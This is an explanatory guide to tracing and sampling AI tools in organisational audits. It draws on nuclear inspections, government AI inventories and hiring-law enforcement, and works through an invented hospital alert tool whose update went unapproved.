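Laboratory auditors also choose a direction. According to the consultancy Advisera, they can trace a sample backwards from the report to its registration, or forwards from its registration. Two of the FDA's rules would also suit AI traces. Reviewers should not have done any of the work they review, and the reviews should include both samples that met legal requirements and samples that did not. An auditor of the invented tool could follow one patient it flagged and one it did not.

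### What inspectors found in nuclear plants

The best evidence that this approach finds hidden faults comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began widely using in-depth inspections of individual safety systems in 1987. Its manual, *Safety System Functional Inspection (SSFI)*, calls the technique a "deep vertical slice". A team examines the design, control of design changes, operation, maintenance, testing and quality assurance of one or two safety systems. In the more usual programmatic inspection, inspectors sample one activity, such as maintenance, across many systems.

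According to the manual, the ideal choice is a system that the plant relies on in an accident and that has changed a lot over the years. If the team finds a weakness, such as wrong settings on the switches that control some valves, it checks how the plant manages switches of that kind throughout the plant. The team also compares its results with the plant's own checks and works out why those checks missed any problems it found. An AI auditor who discovered version 3.4 on the wards could usefully ask why the hospital's AI committee had missed it.

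The inspections became more prominent after 1995, when it emerged that refuelling practices at the Millstone plant in Connecticut did not match what its operator had told the NRC. The NRC's chairman asked what would have led the regulator to notice sooner. The NRC's *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (1997) summarises the operator's own analysis, in which the operator found that its administrative process would not have kept the plant's main safety document accurate even if staff had followed it precisely. An audit that checked only whether staff followed the process could have missed this flaw.

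The NRC then added special design inspections to its normal ones. It budgeted $4.5 million a year for 12 of them, or $375,000 each, plus one full-time staff member. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 98-22* (1998) reports the findings of the first 16. At the D.C. Cook plant, the operator could not show that enough water would drain to the pumps that cool the core after an accident, and it began shutting down both reactors. At H.B. Robinson, the control cables for all three emergency injection pumps ran through the same conduit, so a single accident might have disabled all of them. At Cooper, a modification had left some valves open, causing a leak that could have drained a cooling system when the plant needed it most.

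These plants had been operating with these faults while under routine inspection. The NRC also noted that the plants' own assessments had not always been thorough enough to find such weaknesses.

A later study, the NRC's *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, counted the design problems that plants reported each year. Plants reported between 155 and 184 a year from 1985 to 1987, and about 250 a year in 1988 and 1989, after the in-depth inspections had spread. The number rose again from 194 in 1995 to 563 in 1997. About 70% of the 1997 cases involved design errors from the plant's original licensing, which suggests that inspectors and operators had overlooked many of them for years.

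The timing doesn't prove that the inspections caused the increase. The NRC was also surveying plants and sending them notices about design problems, and operators searched harder when they expected an inspection. The NRC thought that both its teams and the operators' extra effort had raised the count. Plants that received more hours of engineering inspection generally reported more problems, but those hours weren't assigned at random.

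Most of the problems were also minor. Of the 449 the NRC screened for risk in 1997, 22% were potentially significant. Fewer than 1% of that year's design problems counted as possible precursors to a serious accident, but those few made up three of the five precursor events the NRC recorded for the whole industry. In-depth inspection later became part of the NRC's regular programme. When a team of seven examined the South Texas Project in early 2014, the NRC recorded seven violations, all in the lowest of its four categories.

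This record supports using traces to audit AI, but only if auditors do them thoroughly. The NRC sent engineers who could check a plant's calculations against a written account of what each system had to do. An auditor who has only a few hours and the vendor's marketing material should not expect similar results.

### When a model test or a management-system audit is better

To learn how often version 3.4 misses a patient who is getting worse, the auditor needs a model test, which runs the tool on thousands of past cases with known outcomes and counts the errors. Following alerts one at a time would be very slow. A model test is also better for comparing version 3.4 with version 3.2, or for checking whether the tool misses more patients in one ethnic group than in another.

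*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than it did other defendants. The tool's developer replied that the scores were fair by another measure, calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same risk in every group. Both arguments depended on rates across many defendants, so an auditor who followed one defendant's case could not have tested either.

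Model tests also miss problems outside the model. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that a system can fail because of the data feeding it or the way its parts fit together, and that no good benchmarks exist for how people respond to its output. For example, a test of the invented tool's accuracy would not reveal that nurses had muted it.

Researchers have nevertheless concentrated on models. Rismani and colleagues (2025), cited by Davis and colleagues, found that over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. Of the 58 works on system-level auditing that Davis and colleagues reviewed, nearly two thirds proposed an approach without applying an existing one. So there is still little evidence on how well system-level audits of AI work.

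A management-system audit is the better choice when the question is about the whole organisation, such as whether anyone is responsible for AI or whether every update needs approval. The main international standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, and an organisation can hire an outside body to certify that it complies. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI within a stated scope, not how well any one system performs. The auditors normally look at some records from individual systems, so this kind of audit partly overlaps with a trace.

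There doesn't appear to be a study of what ISO/IEC 42001 audits find, but a study of laboratory audits is discouraging. Wilson, Smye and Wallace (2015), in *Meta‐audit of laboratory ISO accreditation inspections*, reassessed 333 audits of a public health laboratory in Belfast against an older ISO standard. In 143 of them the auditors found nothing wrong, and in 170 they found only breaches of the standard that were unlikely to affect results or service. In 17 they found something that might have affected results or service. Only one audit involved a problem likely to have affected results, and the laboratory had discovered it through routine test samples, not through the audit.

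Wilson and colleagues are hardly neutral, since they call accreditation "homeopathy for laboratories". They studied only one laboratory, which may have been well run, and did not separate vertical audits from horizontal ones. Their results still give reason to doubt that a long list of breaches, whether from an audit or a trace, means the auditor has found anything important.

Still, some failures are easiest to find by looking at the whole organization. If a hospital group has no rule about who must approve an update, all of its AI tools are at risk. An auditor can discover this by asking for the rule, which takes less work than tracing the tools one by one.

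## Listing the live systems and choosing which to trace

An auditor who asks an organisation what AI it uses will usually receive its register. In the invented hospital group, the register leaves out 30 of the 150 tools in use, so the auditor has to check that it is complete before choosing which systems to trace.

### What registers leave out

US federal agencies must keep an inventory of their AI uses, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits them for Congress, has checked several of these inventories. It looked especially closely at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, which listed 126 active uses in June 2025. Auditors for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) read documents and interviewed the responsible officials to look for uses missing from the list.

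The IRS's list of AI systems omitted ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities for the agency, partly with biometric technology. IRS officials said they hadn't known that ID.me used AI. The list also omitted several contracted tools that the agency's criminal investigators had for gathering online information. The investigators said that the federal rules had been unclear about commercial tools, and that listing them might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. Officials responsible for missing entries knew that the IRS had a process for governing AI, but didn't know that it applied to AI bought from contractors.

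This explanation is fairly innocent and probably common. IRS purchasing staff told GAO that they buy a result rather than the technology that produces it, so a contract may never mention AI. A Dutch government organisation raised the same worry about its suppliers, telling the national audit office that more and more IT systems have a substantial AI component and that an organisation could now easily bring in AI without knowing it.

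That interview was part of *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), for which the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 government organisations to list their AI systems. They reported 433, including experiments and systems they had stopped using. Only 22 of these were in the government's public algorithm register, although not all of them had to be. The Court did not check whether the lists were complete, so the true number could well be higher.

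The Court also left out AI that civil servants used on their own initiative, such as the "ad hoc" use of ChatGPT that NL Times (2024) mentioned. This kind of use is hard to capture in any register. If a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a public chatbot, the hospital has a live AI tool handling patient data with no contract, approval file or owner.

Registers are also slow to list new systems. The IRS started 43 of its AI uses before it first published an inventory in August 2022, but didn't add them to its internal list until 2023 or later. In November 2022 it began work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats, which it didn't list until June 2025. A critic told FedScoop that a high-impact tool for immigration interviews had been running for a full year before the Department of Homeland Security added it to its public inventory.

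Even when a register includes a tool, it may not list it separately. A single IRS entry covered a model that the agency had built to select tax returns for research audits and two other units now used to pick taxpayers for enforcement audits. Another entry combined a program that translates computer code with a chatbot that answers questions about code. GAO thought these should be separate entries, and the IRS disagreed. If an auditor picked entries at random, the audit model's three quite different uses would share a single chance of being selected.

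### When the auditee decides what counts

Some tools are missing from the list because the auditee has excluded them. The Joint Commission lets each hospital decide whether AI in its washing machines belongs on the register, and governments allow similar discretion. The IRS had to list every regression model in 2023, however simple, but not in 2024. According to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*, the 2025 federal inventory put widely used commercial tools in a separate category so that agencies could focus individual entries on more specialised and higher-impact uses. The total still rose, from about 2,133 the year before to more than 3,600. An auditor comparing two years' lists has to work out how much of the difference comes from a change in what counts as an entry rather than a change in the AI.

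The published list may also be shorter than the internal one. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that an inspector general found 66 uses that Homeland Security had at first omitted from mandatory reporting, including a facial recognition system for immigration enforcement. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) adds that all 66 were on the department's internal inventory but were left off the public one without formal justification. An auditor should ask for the internal list and the reasons for any exclusions.

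New York City's law on hiring algorithms, Local Law 144, shows how audits can miss systems when the auditee decides which ones are covered. Since July 2023, employers in the city have needed an independent bias audit, no more than a year old, for any automated tool that substantially assists or replaces their judgement in hiring or promotion. They must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. But under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists" only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. So two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its own hiring process.

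For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They found no audit report for about 95% of the employers, but the study can't show that those employers were breaking the law. An employer with no published audit might have no such tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might have posted the report somewhere hard to find. The researchers call this situation "null compliance" because outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

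The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good. Auditors compare the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups, and a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination in US employment law. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most hiring tools pass, but an employer with a bad result has good reasons to keep it private or to decide that the law doesn't apply, since publishing could invite a federal discrimination claim. So the published audits may well cover systems that are better documented or better run than is typical.

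The city's enforcement did little to correct this. The New York State Comptroller, who audits the city from outside, examined it in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The responsible city department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has since agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which would bring it closer to tracing.

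### Testing the register before using it

An auditor can test whether a register is complete by building a second list from other records. Growth in a register doesn't show that it is complete. The Comptroller found that New York City still had no full inventory of its own AI and relied on agencies to self-report. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The Dutch public register grew from 675 algorithms to 1,000 in about eight months of 2025. The minister responsible still asked the government's internal auditors to test its completeness, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025).

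Purchasing records are a good place to start. GAO suggested that the IRS search its contracts for keywords, and an official who had piloted this thought it feasible. Purchasing staff warned that a contract may not contain the word "AI" or describe any AI technology, and a search would have missed ID.me if its contract was written that way. An auditor can get round this by asking each of the largest software and service suppliers, in writing, which of its functions use AI. Suppliers also add AI to products their customers already own, so the question has to cover updates as well as new purchases.

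Network logs can show the use of AI tools the organisation never bought, because they record which outside services its computers connect to. They can show, for example, that 40 people on one corridor use a public chatbot every day. They won't show what staff do on their own phones, and they may not distinguish an AI feature from the rest of an approved program. The auditor needs only the names of the services and rough counts, not what anyone typed, and the organisation will probably be more willing to hand the logs over if that is all the auditor asks for.

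Complaints and incident reports can reveal tools that the other records miss. A patient may object to a letter that no human seems to have written, or a nurse may report an alarm that isn't on the register. But a lack of complaints or reports means little until the auditor has checked that they get through. Auditors can easily copy the Comptroller's test calls to check this. In a hospital, the auditor could arrange with a manager to submit a harmless test report about an AI tool and see whether it reaches anyone responsible for AI.

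With two lists, the auditor can also estimate how many tools are on neither, by a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose that the invented auditor ignores the register and finds 50 tools from invoices, logs and complaints, and that 40 of them turn out to be on it. The register then seems to hold about 40/50, or 80%, of the tools in use. Since it has 120 entries, the estimated total is:

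120 × 50 / 40 = 150

This estimate is reliable only if tools on the register are no more likely than others to turn up in the auditor's search. They usually are more likely, because a tool with a contract and an owner leaves more records. The estimate is therefore probably too low, and the auditor should treat it as a minimum.

Each tool the auditor adds in this way is itself a finding if the organisation's own rules required someone to list it. The auditor should also list retired tools separately, to avoid missing cases like the Dutch benefits model.

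### Five ways to choose, and how clean cases get in

Letting the auditee nominate a tool is the simplest way to choose, but the auditee knows which of its tools have complete files and helpful owners, and may suggest one of those without meaning to mislead. A good result therefore shows only that the organisation can run one tool well. A bad result is much more informative, because if the tool a hospital nominated has an unapproved version running on the wards, there is little reason to expect better from the rest.

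The auditor can prevent anyone from choosing which tools to trace by numbering them and having a computer pick at random, so that each has the same chance. The sample can still favour clean cases if the register used for the draw leaves out neglected tools. Substitutions can also bias it. Suppose the auditee says that the owner of tool 87 is on leave and offers tool 88 instead. After three such substitutions, the sample has shifted towards tools whose owners are easy to find. The auditor should draw a numbered list of reserves beforehand, use them in order, and report every tool that the auditee did not make available.

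The auditor can also group the tools by risk and draw at random within each group, taking more from the riskier ones. The weakness is that the risk ratings usually come from the auditee. In the Dutch survey, three organisations used AI to compare fingerprints, and one rated its system as minimal risk under the EU's AI law, another as limited risk and the third as high risk. They may have used the systems for different purposes, which would justify different ratings. But a lower rating also means fewer duties, and Ewout Irrgang, vice-president of the Netherlands Court of Audit, warned of this incentive in the Court's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024). If an organisation underrates its riskiest tools, they will end up in the group from which the auditor draws least.

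Homeland Security has a tool, ELITE, that finds addresses in records for immigration officers. Federal guidance presumes that tools of this type are high-impact, but the department decided that this one was not, as EconoTimes reports. Officers check the leads before acting, which may justify that rating. An auditor choosing a sample doesn't have to settle whether the rating is right, and can put any tool with a disputed rating in the high-impact group.

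Hospital surveyors mostly target by risk. The Joint Commission advises hospitals rehearsing a tracer to cover both rare and common dangerous activities. This seems right for AI too, since staff may forget how to handle a tool they open twice a year. Targeting by risk can introduce an easily overlooked bias towards well-documented systems, because organisations do most of their paperwork on the systems they already consider risky. The Dutch organisations had made no risk assessment for more than half of all the systems they reported, but for only a third of those they rated high-risk. An auditor who examined only the high-risk group would have thought the government's records were better than they were.

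A surveyor who targets cases can also change the choice at the last minute. *Accreditation Field Report* (2004) describes a survey of Paradise Valley Hospital in California. The hospital had expected surveyors to concentrate on heart and lung patients because it already collected performance data on them, but only two of about 12 tracers were in categories with such data. On the way to see one patient in intensive care, a surveyor decided to trace a different patient in another unit. The hospital's director of performance improvement said that the difficulty for management was not knowing where the surveyors were going. This is an advantage of letting surveyors choose, because an organization can't tidy up a case in advance if it can't predict which one they will trace.

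Even starting from failures can favour clean cases, because a tool appears in the incident log only if someone noticed a failure, knew where to report it and bothered to do so. The best-monitored tools may therefore have the longest records of failure, while a tool that nobody monitors has none. In the invented group, the auditor should be more suspicious of a busy tool with no recorded incidents in two years than of one with six incidents and six fixes.

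### Do inspectors choose better than chance?

A field experiment in India gives good evidence that they sometimes do. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state environmental regulator in Gujarat, which was inspecting many factories less often than its rules required. The researchers selected factories at random and raised their inspections to the required minimum, so the regulator did not choose where the extra visits went.

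Factories randomly selected for extra inspections were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator found no more extreme polluters, meaning factories that emitted at least five times the legal limit, and average emissions did not fall significantly. The regulator was already directing its own inspections to the worst factories, so visits to random ones mostly found minor violations. The researchers estimated, using a model fitted to the data, that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

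The factor of three depends on the model, and the regulator had dealt with these factories for years, an advantage that an AI auditor usually lacks. An auditor meeting a hospital group for the first time knows only what the group has told them, so their first guesses about which systems have problems could be little better than chance. The result is more relevant to an auditor who returns every year or who can read the incident log before choosing.

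Research on US workplace safety suggests that using data to choose which workplaces to inspect could prevent more injuries than inspectors' usual choices. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a programme in which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspected workplaces with high injury rates, chosen partly at random. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, over the next five years. Using machine learning, the researchers estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to prevent the most. Inspecting those with the highest predicted number of injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

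This study was possible because OSHA chose some workplaces at random. If inspectors had picked every workplace themselves, the researchers could not easily have separated the effect of a visit from whatever had led inspectors there. An organisation that audits AI every year has the same reason to choose some traces at random, even if its targeting is good, because otherwise it can't find out whether the targeting works. But OSHA also had years of injury counts from thousands of workplaces, and few hospitals have comparable data for their AI tools.

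Both studies measured harm prevented, but an auditor is more interested in how common violations are. Random inspection may be the best way to learn what share of Gujarat's factories break the rules, even if it is a poor way to reduce air pollution there.

### How medical-device reviewers pick files

Under the European Union's medical-device rules (Regulation 2017/745), which also cover medical software, an independent reviewer called a notified body examines the manufacturer's quality management and then the technical files of particular devices. It reviews the file of every device in the highest-risk class, which includes heart valves, and a sample of files for most medium-risk devices. Under EU guidance, the sample should include at least one file from each broad category of device in the lower medium-risk class and at least one from each narrower group in the upper one.

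The notified body, not the manufacturer, chooses the files. It must consider how new the technology is, how similar the devices are in design and manufacture, what they are for, and what earlier reviews found, and it must document its reasons. An AI auditor could adopt nearly all of this, including the rule that the most dangerous systems are all examined rather than sampled. If the invented group had three tools that could directly cause a death, the auditor could trace all three and sample from the other 147.

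This method spreads the reviewer's attention over different kinds of product, but it doesn't produce a failure rate, because the chosen file represents its group only if the manufacturer handles all the devices in the group alike. Missing entries are less of a problem for devices than for AI tools in hospitals, since a manufacturer can't lawfully sell a medium-risk device without a certificate that covers it, while a hospital can run an AI tool for years without telling anyone.

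### What ten traces can and can't rule out

Suppose that the auditor can afford ten traces and draws them at random. If a list has N tools, of which F have serious control failures, and the auditor traces n of them, the chance of missing every failure is:

P(miss) = C(N − F, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula divides the number of samples with no failing tool by the number of possible samples. For ten traces from the register, where 5 of the 120 tools are failing, this equals the chance that the first tool is sound, 115/120, times the chance that the next one is too, 114/119, and so on down to 106/111. The result is about 64%.

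| How the auditor draws the traces | Failing tools within reach | Chance of missing them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the 120 listed tools | 5 | 64% |
| 10 from all 150 tools | 15 | 34% |
| 5 from the 120 listed and 5 from the 30 unlisted | 15 | 9% |
| 26 from all 150 tools | 15 | 5% |

Completing the list cuts the chance of missing every failure almost in half, with the same number of traces. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, the auditor needs 26 traces from the full list, compared with 54 from the register alone. Checking invoices and network logs to complete the list may therefore be a better use of time than running more traces.

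Splitting the same ten traces equally between listed and unlisted tools does better still, because a third of the unlisted tools are failing, compared with about 4% of the listed ones. The auditor wouldn't know those rates beforehand, but could reasonably guess that tools nobody registered are in worse condition. If the failures were mostly among the listed tools instead, the split would do worse than a plain random draw.

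These figures describe how likely the auditor is to find something. If all ten traces are clean, a reader will want to know how bad things could still be. For a large population in which a share p of the systems are failing, the chance that n random traces are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

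p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten traces, p is about 26%, so if more than that share of the systems were failing, ten clean traces would happen less than one time in 20. The limit is slightly lower for a small population. For the invented group's 150 tools, the limit after ten clean traces is 37 failing tools, or about 25%. An auditor would need 59 traces, all clean, to lower the limit for a large population to 5%.

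The calculation also assumes that a trace always exposes a serious failure in the tool it follows. If traces caught only half of such failures, ten clean traces would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 52%. Nobody has measured how often traces of AI tools miss failures, so the 26% limit is optimistic. The formula gives no limit for a sample that somebody chose, such as ten tools nominated by the auditee.

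### Dividing the traces between chance and judgement

With so few traces, an auditor should choose some systems at random and others by judgement, and keep the two sets of results separate. For ten traces in the invented group, a sensible plan would be to pick three listed tools and three unlisted ones at random, then choose four more by judgement. The six random traces would have about a 25% chance of missing every failure, which is lower than the chance with ten random traces drawn from the whole list without splitting it. The other four could cover the nurses' alert tool, a tool involved in a complaint, one that the vendor has just updated, and a busy one with a suspiciously empty incident log.

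The auditor can use the random part to estimate the failure rate for all 150 tools, but only roughly, and only if each group is weighted by its size. Suppose that none of the three listed tools fails and one of the three unlisted ones does. The raw failure rate is one in six, or 17%. But unlisted tools make up only a fifth of the total, so the weighted estimate is a third of 20%, or about 7%. The actual rate in the example is 10%, and an estimate this close would be lucky with only six traces.

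The four targeted traces can show that a particular tool is failing, and often why, which may be what the hospital most needs to know. But the auditor can't use them to estimate what share of the group's tools are failing. If three of the four fail, those three tools need attention, but it doesn't follow that 75% of the group's AI is out of control. If all four are sound, that is reassuring about those four, and mildly reassuring about the rest if the auditor had good reasons to expect trouble in those four. Counting failures also can't show whether the cause of one affects other tools.

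The auditor should make the random draw before reading any files and record how it was done, so that someone else can repeat it. The auditor should wait as long as is practical before telling the auditee which tools were drawn, because a typical tool may not stay typical once the auditee knows it was chosen. If the auditee refuses access to one of these tools, the auditor should report the refusal and count the tool as untested. If the auditor drew a replacement instead, the auditee could keep its worst tools out of the sample by refusing access to them.

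## Tracing data, versions and approvals

Once the auditor has chosen a tool, the auditee will usually offer its approval file first, but that file may describe an old version. The invented hospital group, for example, approved version 3.2 of its alert tool but runs version 3.4. The auditor should therefore first establish exactly what is running, then work back through the decision to go live, the risk rating, the local tests, the data behind them, the contract and the original purpose.

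| Step | Record to ask for | Person to question | Independent check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What is running | Installation log and settings | Technician who maintains the tool | Read the version and settings from the live system | Nobody can name the version without asking the vendor |
| 2. Go-live decision | Signed approval and any conditions | Person who signed it | Compare its date, version and sites with the installation log | Sign-off dated after launch, or naming no version |
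| 3. Risk rating | Rating form and the rules for filling it in | Person who rated the tool, and a nurse who uses it | Rate the tool again from what it does now | A new tool rated as routine business |
| 4. Local testing | Test plan and results | Analyst who ran the test | Recalculate the result from the raw scores | No pass mark, or one set after the results came in |
| 5. Evaluation data | Description of the data | Analyst who assembled it | Count the cases by hospital and month | A hospital that uses the tool but supplied no cases |
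| 6. Contract | Contract, amendments and update notices | Contract manager | Compare the vendor's release notes with the hospital's change records | The vendor can update the tool without telling anyone |
| 7. Original purpose | Request or business case | Person who asked for the tool | Compare it with who uses the tool now, and for what | A current use that nobody assessed |

The signs in the last column justify a closer look but don't prove a failure. The auditor also needs to question both technical and clinical staff. According to the UK National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, the people who develop a model almost never own it within the decision-making process. In a hospital, the analyst who tested the alert tool may not know which wards use it, and the head nurse may not know that it has a threshold.

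### What is running

An auditor needs more than a version number. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023) distinguishes the model from the system around it and from the whole process that leads to a decision. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, commissioned the checklist, but the checklist does not necessarily reflect the board's official position. For the alert tool, the auditor would record the model version, the alert threshold, the software that supplies each patient's pulse and blood pressure, the program that sends the warning to a nurse, and the supplier of each part.

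A tool built on a language model has more parts to record, including the prompt (here, the standing instructions sent with every request), the documents the model can search and the filters on its answers. Staff or a supplier can change any of these without changing the model's version number.

The auditor should watch while the technician opens the settings on the live system, preferably on several wards, since a hospital may update wards at different times. If the supplier has digitally signed the software, the auditor can also confirm that the installed files are the ones the supplier released. Galdon Clavell's checklist includes whether the signature covers the code and any additional files, which is useful because a threshold may be stored in a separate settings file.

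In the invented example, the auditors discover the changed threshold at this step. The tool gives each patient a score from 0 to 1 and warns a nurse when the score reaches the threshold. The hospital group approved a threshold of 0.60, but the settings screen shows 0.70, and nobody can find a record of approval for the change.

The auditor can use the tool's log to check the threshold without relying on the technician. If the tool scored thousands of patients last month and gave no warning for any score below 0.70, the threshold was almost certainly not 0.60. The auditor can then search the log for the day warnings for scores between 0.60 and 0.70 stopped. If the hospital installed version 3.4 that day, the update may have overwritten the hospital's setting without anyone deciding to change it. If the warnings stopped on another day, someone probably changed the setting by hand, and the auditor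 can ask who had permission to do so.

The log can also show how much the change matters. Suppose that version 3.4 scored 2,000 patients in a month and that 60 of them got worse:

| Threshold | Patients at or above it | Of these, patients who got worse | False alarms | Share of the 60 caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 300 | 45 | 255 | 75% |
| 0.70 | 180 | 36 | 144 | 60% |

Raising the threshold gives nurses 111 fewer false alarms but leaves 9 more deteriorating patients without a warning. A committee could reasonably prefer either threshold, but no committee made the choice. The auditor can do this calculation only if the log includes the scores of patients who did not trigger a warning.

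The old test results can't replace it, because versions 3.2 and 3.4 may give the same patient different scores. The vendor may have raised the threshold because version 3.4 gives everyone higher scores. That could be a good reason for the change, but someone should have recorded the reason.

### The decision to go live

A signed approval covers a running tool only if it names the version and settings in use, includes the place where the tool is running, and was given before the tool went live there.

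The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) describes a late sign-off. The tax office uses AI models to help find incorrect claims for work-related expenses. In April 2021, it drafted a short assessment of whether the project needed a full privacy review, but only the project manager approved it. The tax office put the first model into use that August and did not complete an assessment with the project sponsor's approval until July 2022, about 11 months later.

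An auditor who checked only that the signature existed would have missed the delay. But the delay was less serious than launching without any assessment, since someone had considered privacy beforehand and the tax office itself noticed the sponsor's missing approval. When a signature is late, the auditor should look for minutes or emails from before the launch showing that the right person had already agreed. If there are any, the fault is in the record-keeping; otherwise, the tool may have gone live without approval.

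An approval without testing is more worrying. The Australian National Audit Office examined 14 models that the tax office had put into use between July 2023 and May 2024. The business side had approved all 14, but the tax office provided no evidence that any had undergone user acceptance testing, in which the people who will use a system confirm that it does what they need. The auditors also saw cases of staff reviewing their own code changes. For two of the 14 models, the tax office had not kept developers from putting their own work into use.

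An auditor should ask the person who signed an approval what they read before signing and what would have made them refuse. Someone who can't answer may have signed only because the form required it.

The tax office's privacy assessment also shows why an auditor should test a risk rating. In it, the office concluded that a full review was unnecessary because the project involved "current" business-as-usual processes. Checking expense claims was routine, but using a new model to choose which ones to check was arguably not. An auditor can test such a rating by rating the tool again from what it does now, without relying on the form. For example, the hospital group may have rated the alert tool as low-risk because nurses checked every patient. If they now check some patients only after a warning, that rating is out of date.

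### The tests and their data

A vendor's test results from other hospitals are weak evidence of how well a tool works in this one. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will validate it on a sample representative of the place where it will be used. It also advises them to find out whether anyone has tested the tool for the populations they serve.

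The local test report should state the version, the threshold, the pass mark and when it was set. At the Australian tax office, signed memos closed the tests for 12 of the 14 models, but these showed only that each model ran successfully from start to finish. The tax office provided no evidence that it had set a performance level the models had to reach before going live.

To check a result, the auditor can ask the analyst for a file listing each past patient's score and outcome. The auditor can then recalculate in a few minutes what share of deteriorating patients the tool caught. Running the model again is a stronger check, but the hospital may no longer have the old version or the old data.

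The tax office kept past versions of its code, but for one model it had not recorded which versions of other companies' software it used. It also told the auditors that it had to balance keeping data to reproduce results against deleting data it no longer needed. Galdon Clavell suggests that the organisation compromise by keeping a sample of the training data for audits, after considering the risk to the people in it.

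In the invented example, the auditor also uses the test file to find the missing hospital. The analysts reported using patients from every hospital in the group, which was true when they wrote it. Another hospital joined the following year, and the IT department connected it to the tool along with the group's other systems. The auditor compares the hospitals in the live alert log with those in the test file and finds one that appears only in the log. *Auditing AI systems in practice* recommends a similar check on whether data come from the correct period and places.

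This shows only that the group doesn't know how well the tool works at the new hospital, not that it works badly there. The patients may be similar, or the staff may measure blood pressure less often, causing the tool to miss more patients who get worse. The group can find out by running the tool on that hospital's past patients.

An average for the whole group could easily hide a problem. Suppose the new hospital has 10% of the group's deteriorating patients, and the tool catches 40% of them there and 75% elsewhere. The overall figure would be 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 40% = 71.5%, which looks only slightly worse than before.

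### The contract and the original purpose

The auditor can learn from the contract whether the vendor must announce updates, whether the hospital can delay them, who sets the threshold and who must test a new version. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that vendors and the people who monitor a tool have a clear way to tell each other about changes, since an update may call for an unplanned performance check.

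The auditor can test whether this works by comparing the vendor's release notes with the hospital's change records. In the invented example, the release notes describe versions 3.3 and 3.4, while the hospital's records stop at 3.2. The auditor should then find out where the notices went. If the vendor emailed them to a purchasing officer who left last year, the vendor did what it promised, but the hospital had no working control over updates.

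The last step is to find out why the hospital wanted the tool. Without a record of the reason, nobody can judge whether the tool has achieved its purpose. The Australian tax office, for example, developed software to help staff find relevant information in documents from taxpayers, partly to finish cases faster. Because the office had stated this aim, evaluators could check whether the software met it. Their draft evaluation of the 2022 pilot found no significant reduction in processing time. The software was still in an extended pilot in July 2024.

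Galdon Clavell points out that an audit starts from an existing system and so doesn't prompt anyone to ask whether that system should exist. The auditor can partly make up for this by going back to the original request and asking what else the hospital considered. If the aim was to notice deteriorating patients sooner, the hospital might have compared the tool with more frequent checks by nurses.

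### What an audit trail should contain

All of this is much easier when the organisation has kept a good audit trail. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose one that puts technical events and human decisions in a single record, in time order and in a form that reveals later tampering. They designed it for language models, but most of the contents would suit other AI systems too:

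- **Choice of model:** its name, version and source, any limits on its use, and who is responsible for it
- **Preparation:** the versions of the data, prompts and settings, with the test results and what the tests covered
- **Approval:** who authorised the system, for what use, and with what conditions or exceptions
- **Deployment:** which approved version is running, where and since when, its settings, and who can change it or restore an earlier version
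- **Operation:** when and how much people used it, incidents, and updates, each with a reason, a new evaluation and a new approval.

Most importantly, the trail must tie each approved version to a specific deployment. A hospital might keep its approvals in committee minutes and its installations in an IT log, with nothing to connect them. If both records use the same identifiers, a computer can match them and show whether an installation came before or after its approval. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the rules for high-risk systems could require an approval covering the deployment before it goes ahead. In the invented group, such a check could have flagged version 3.4 on the day it arrived.

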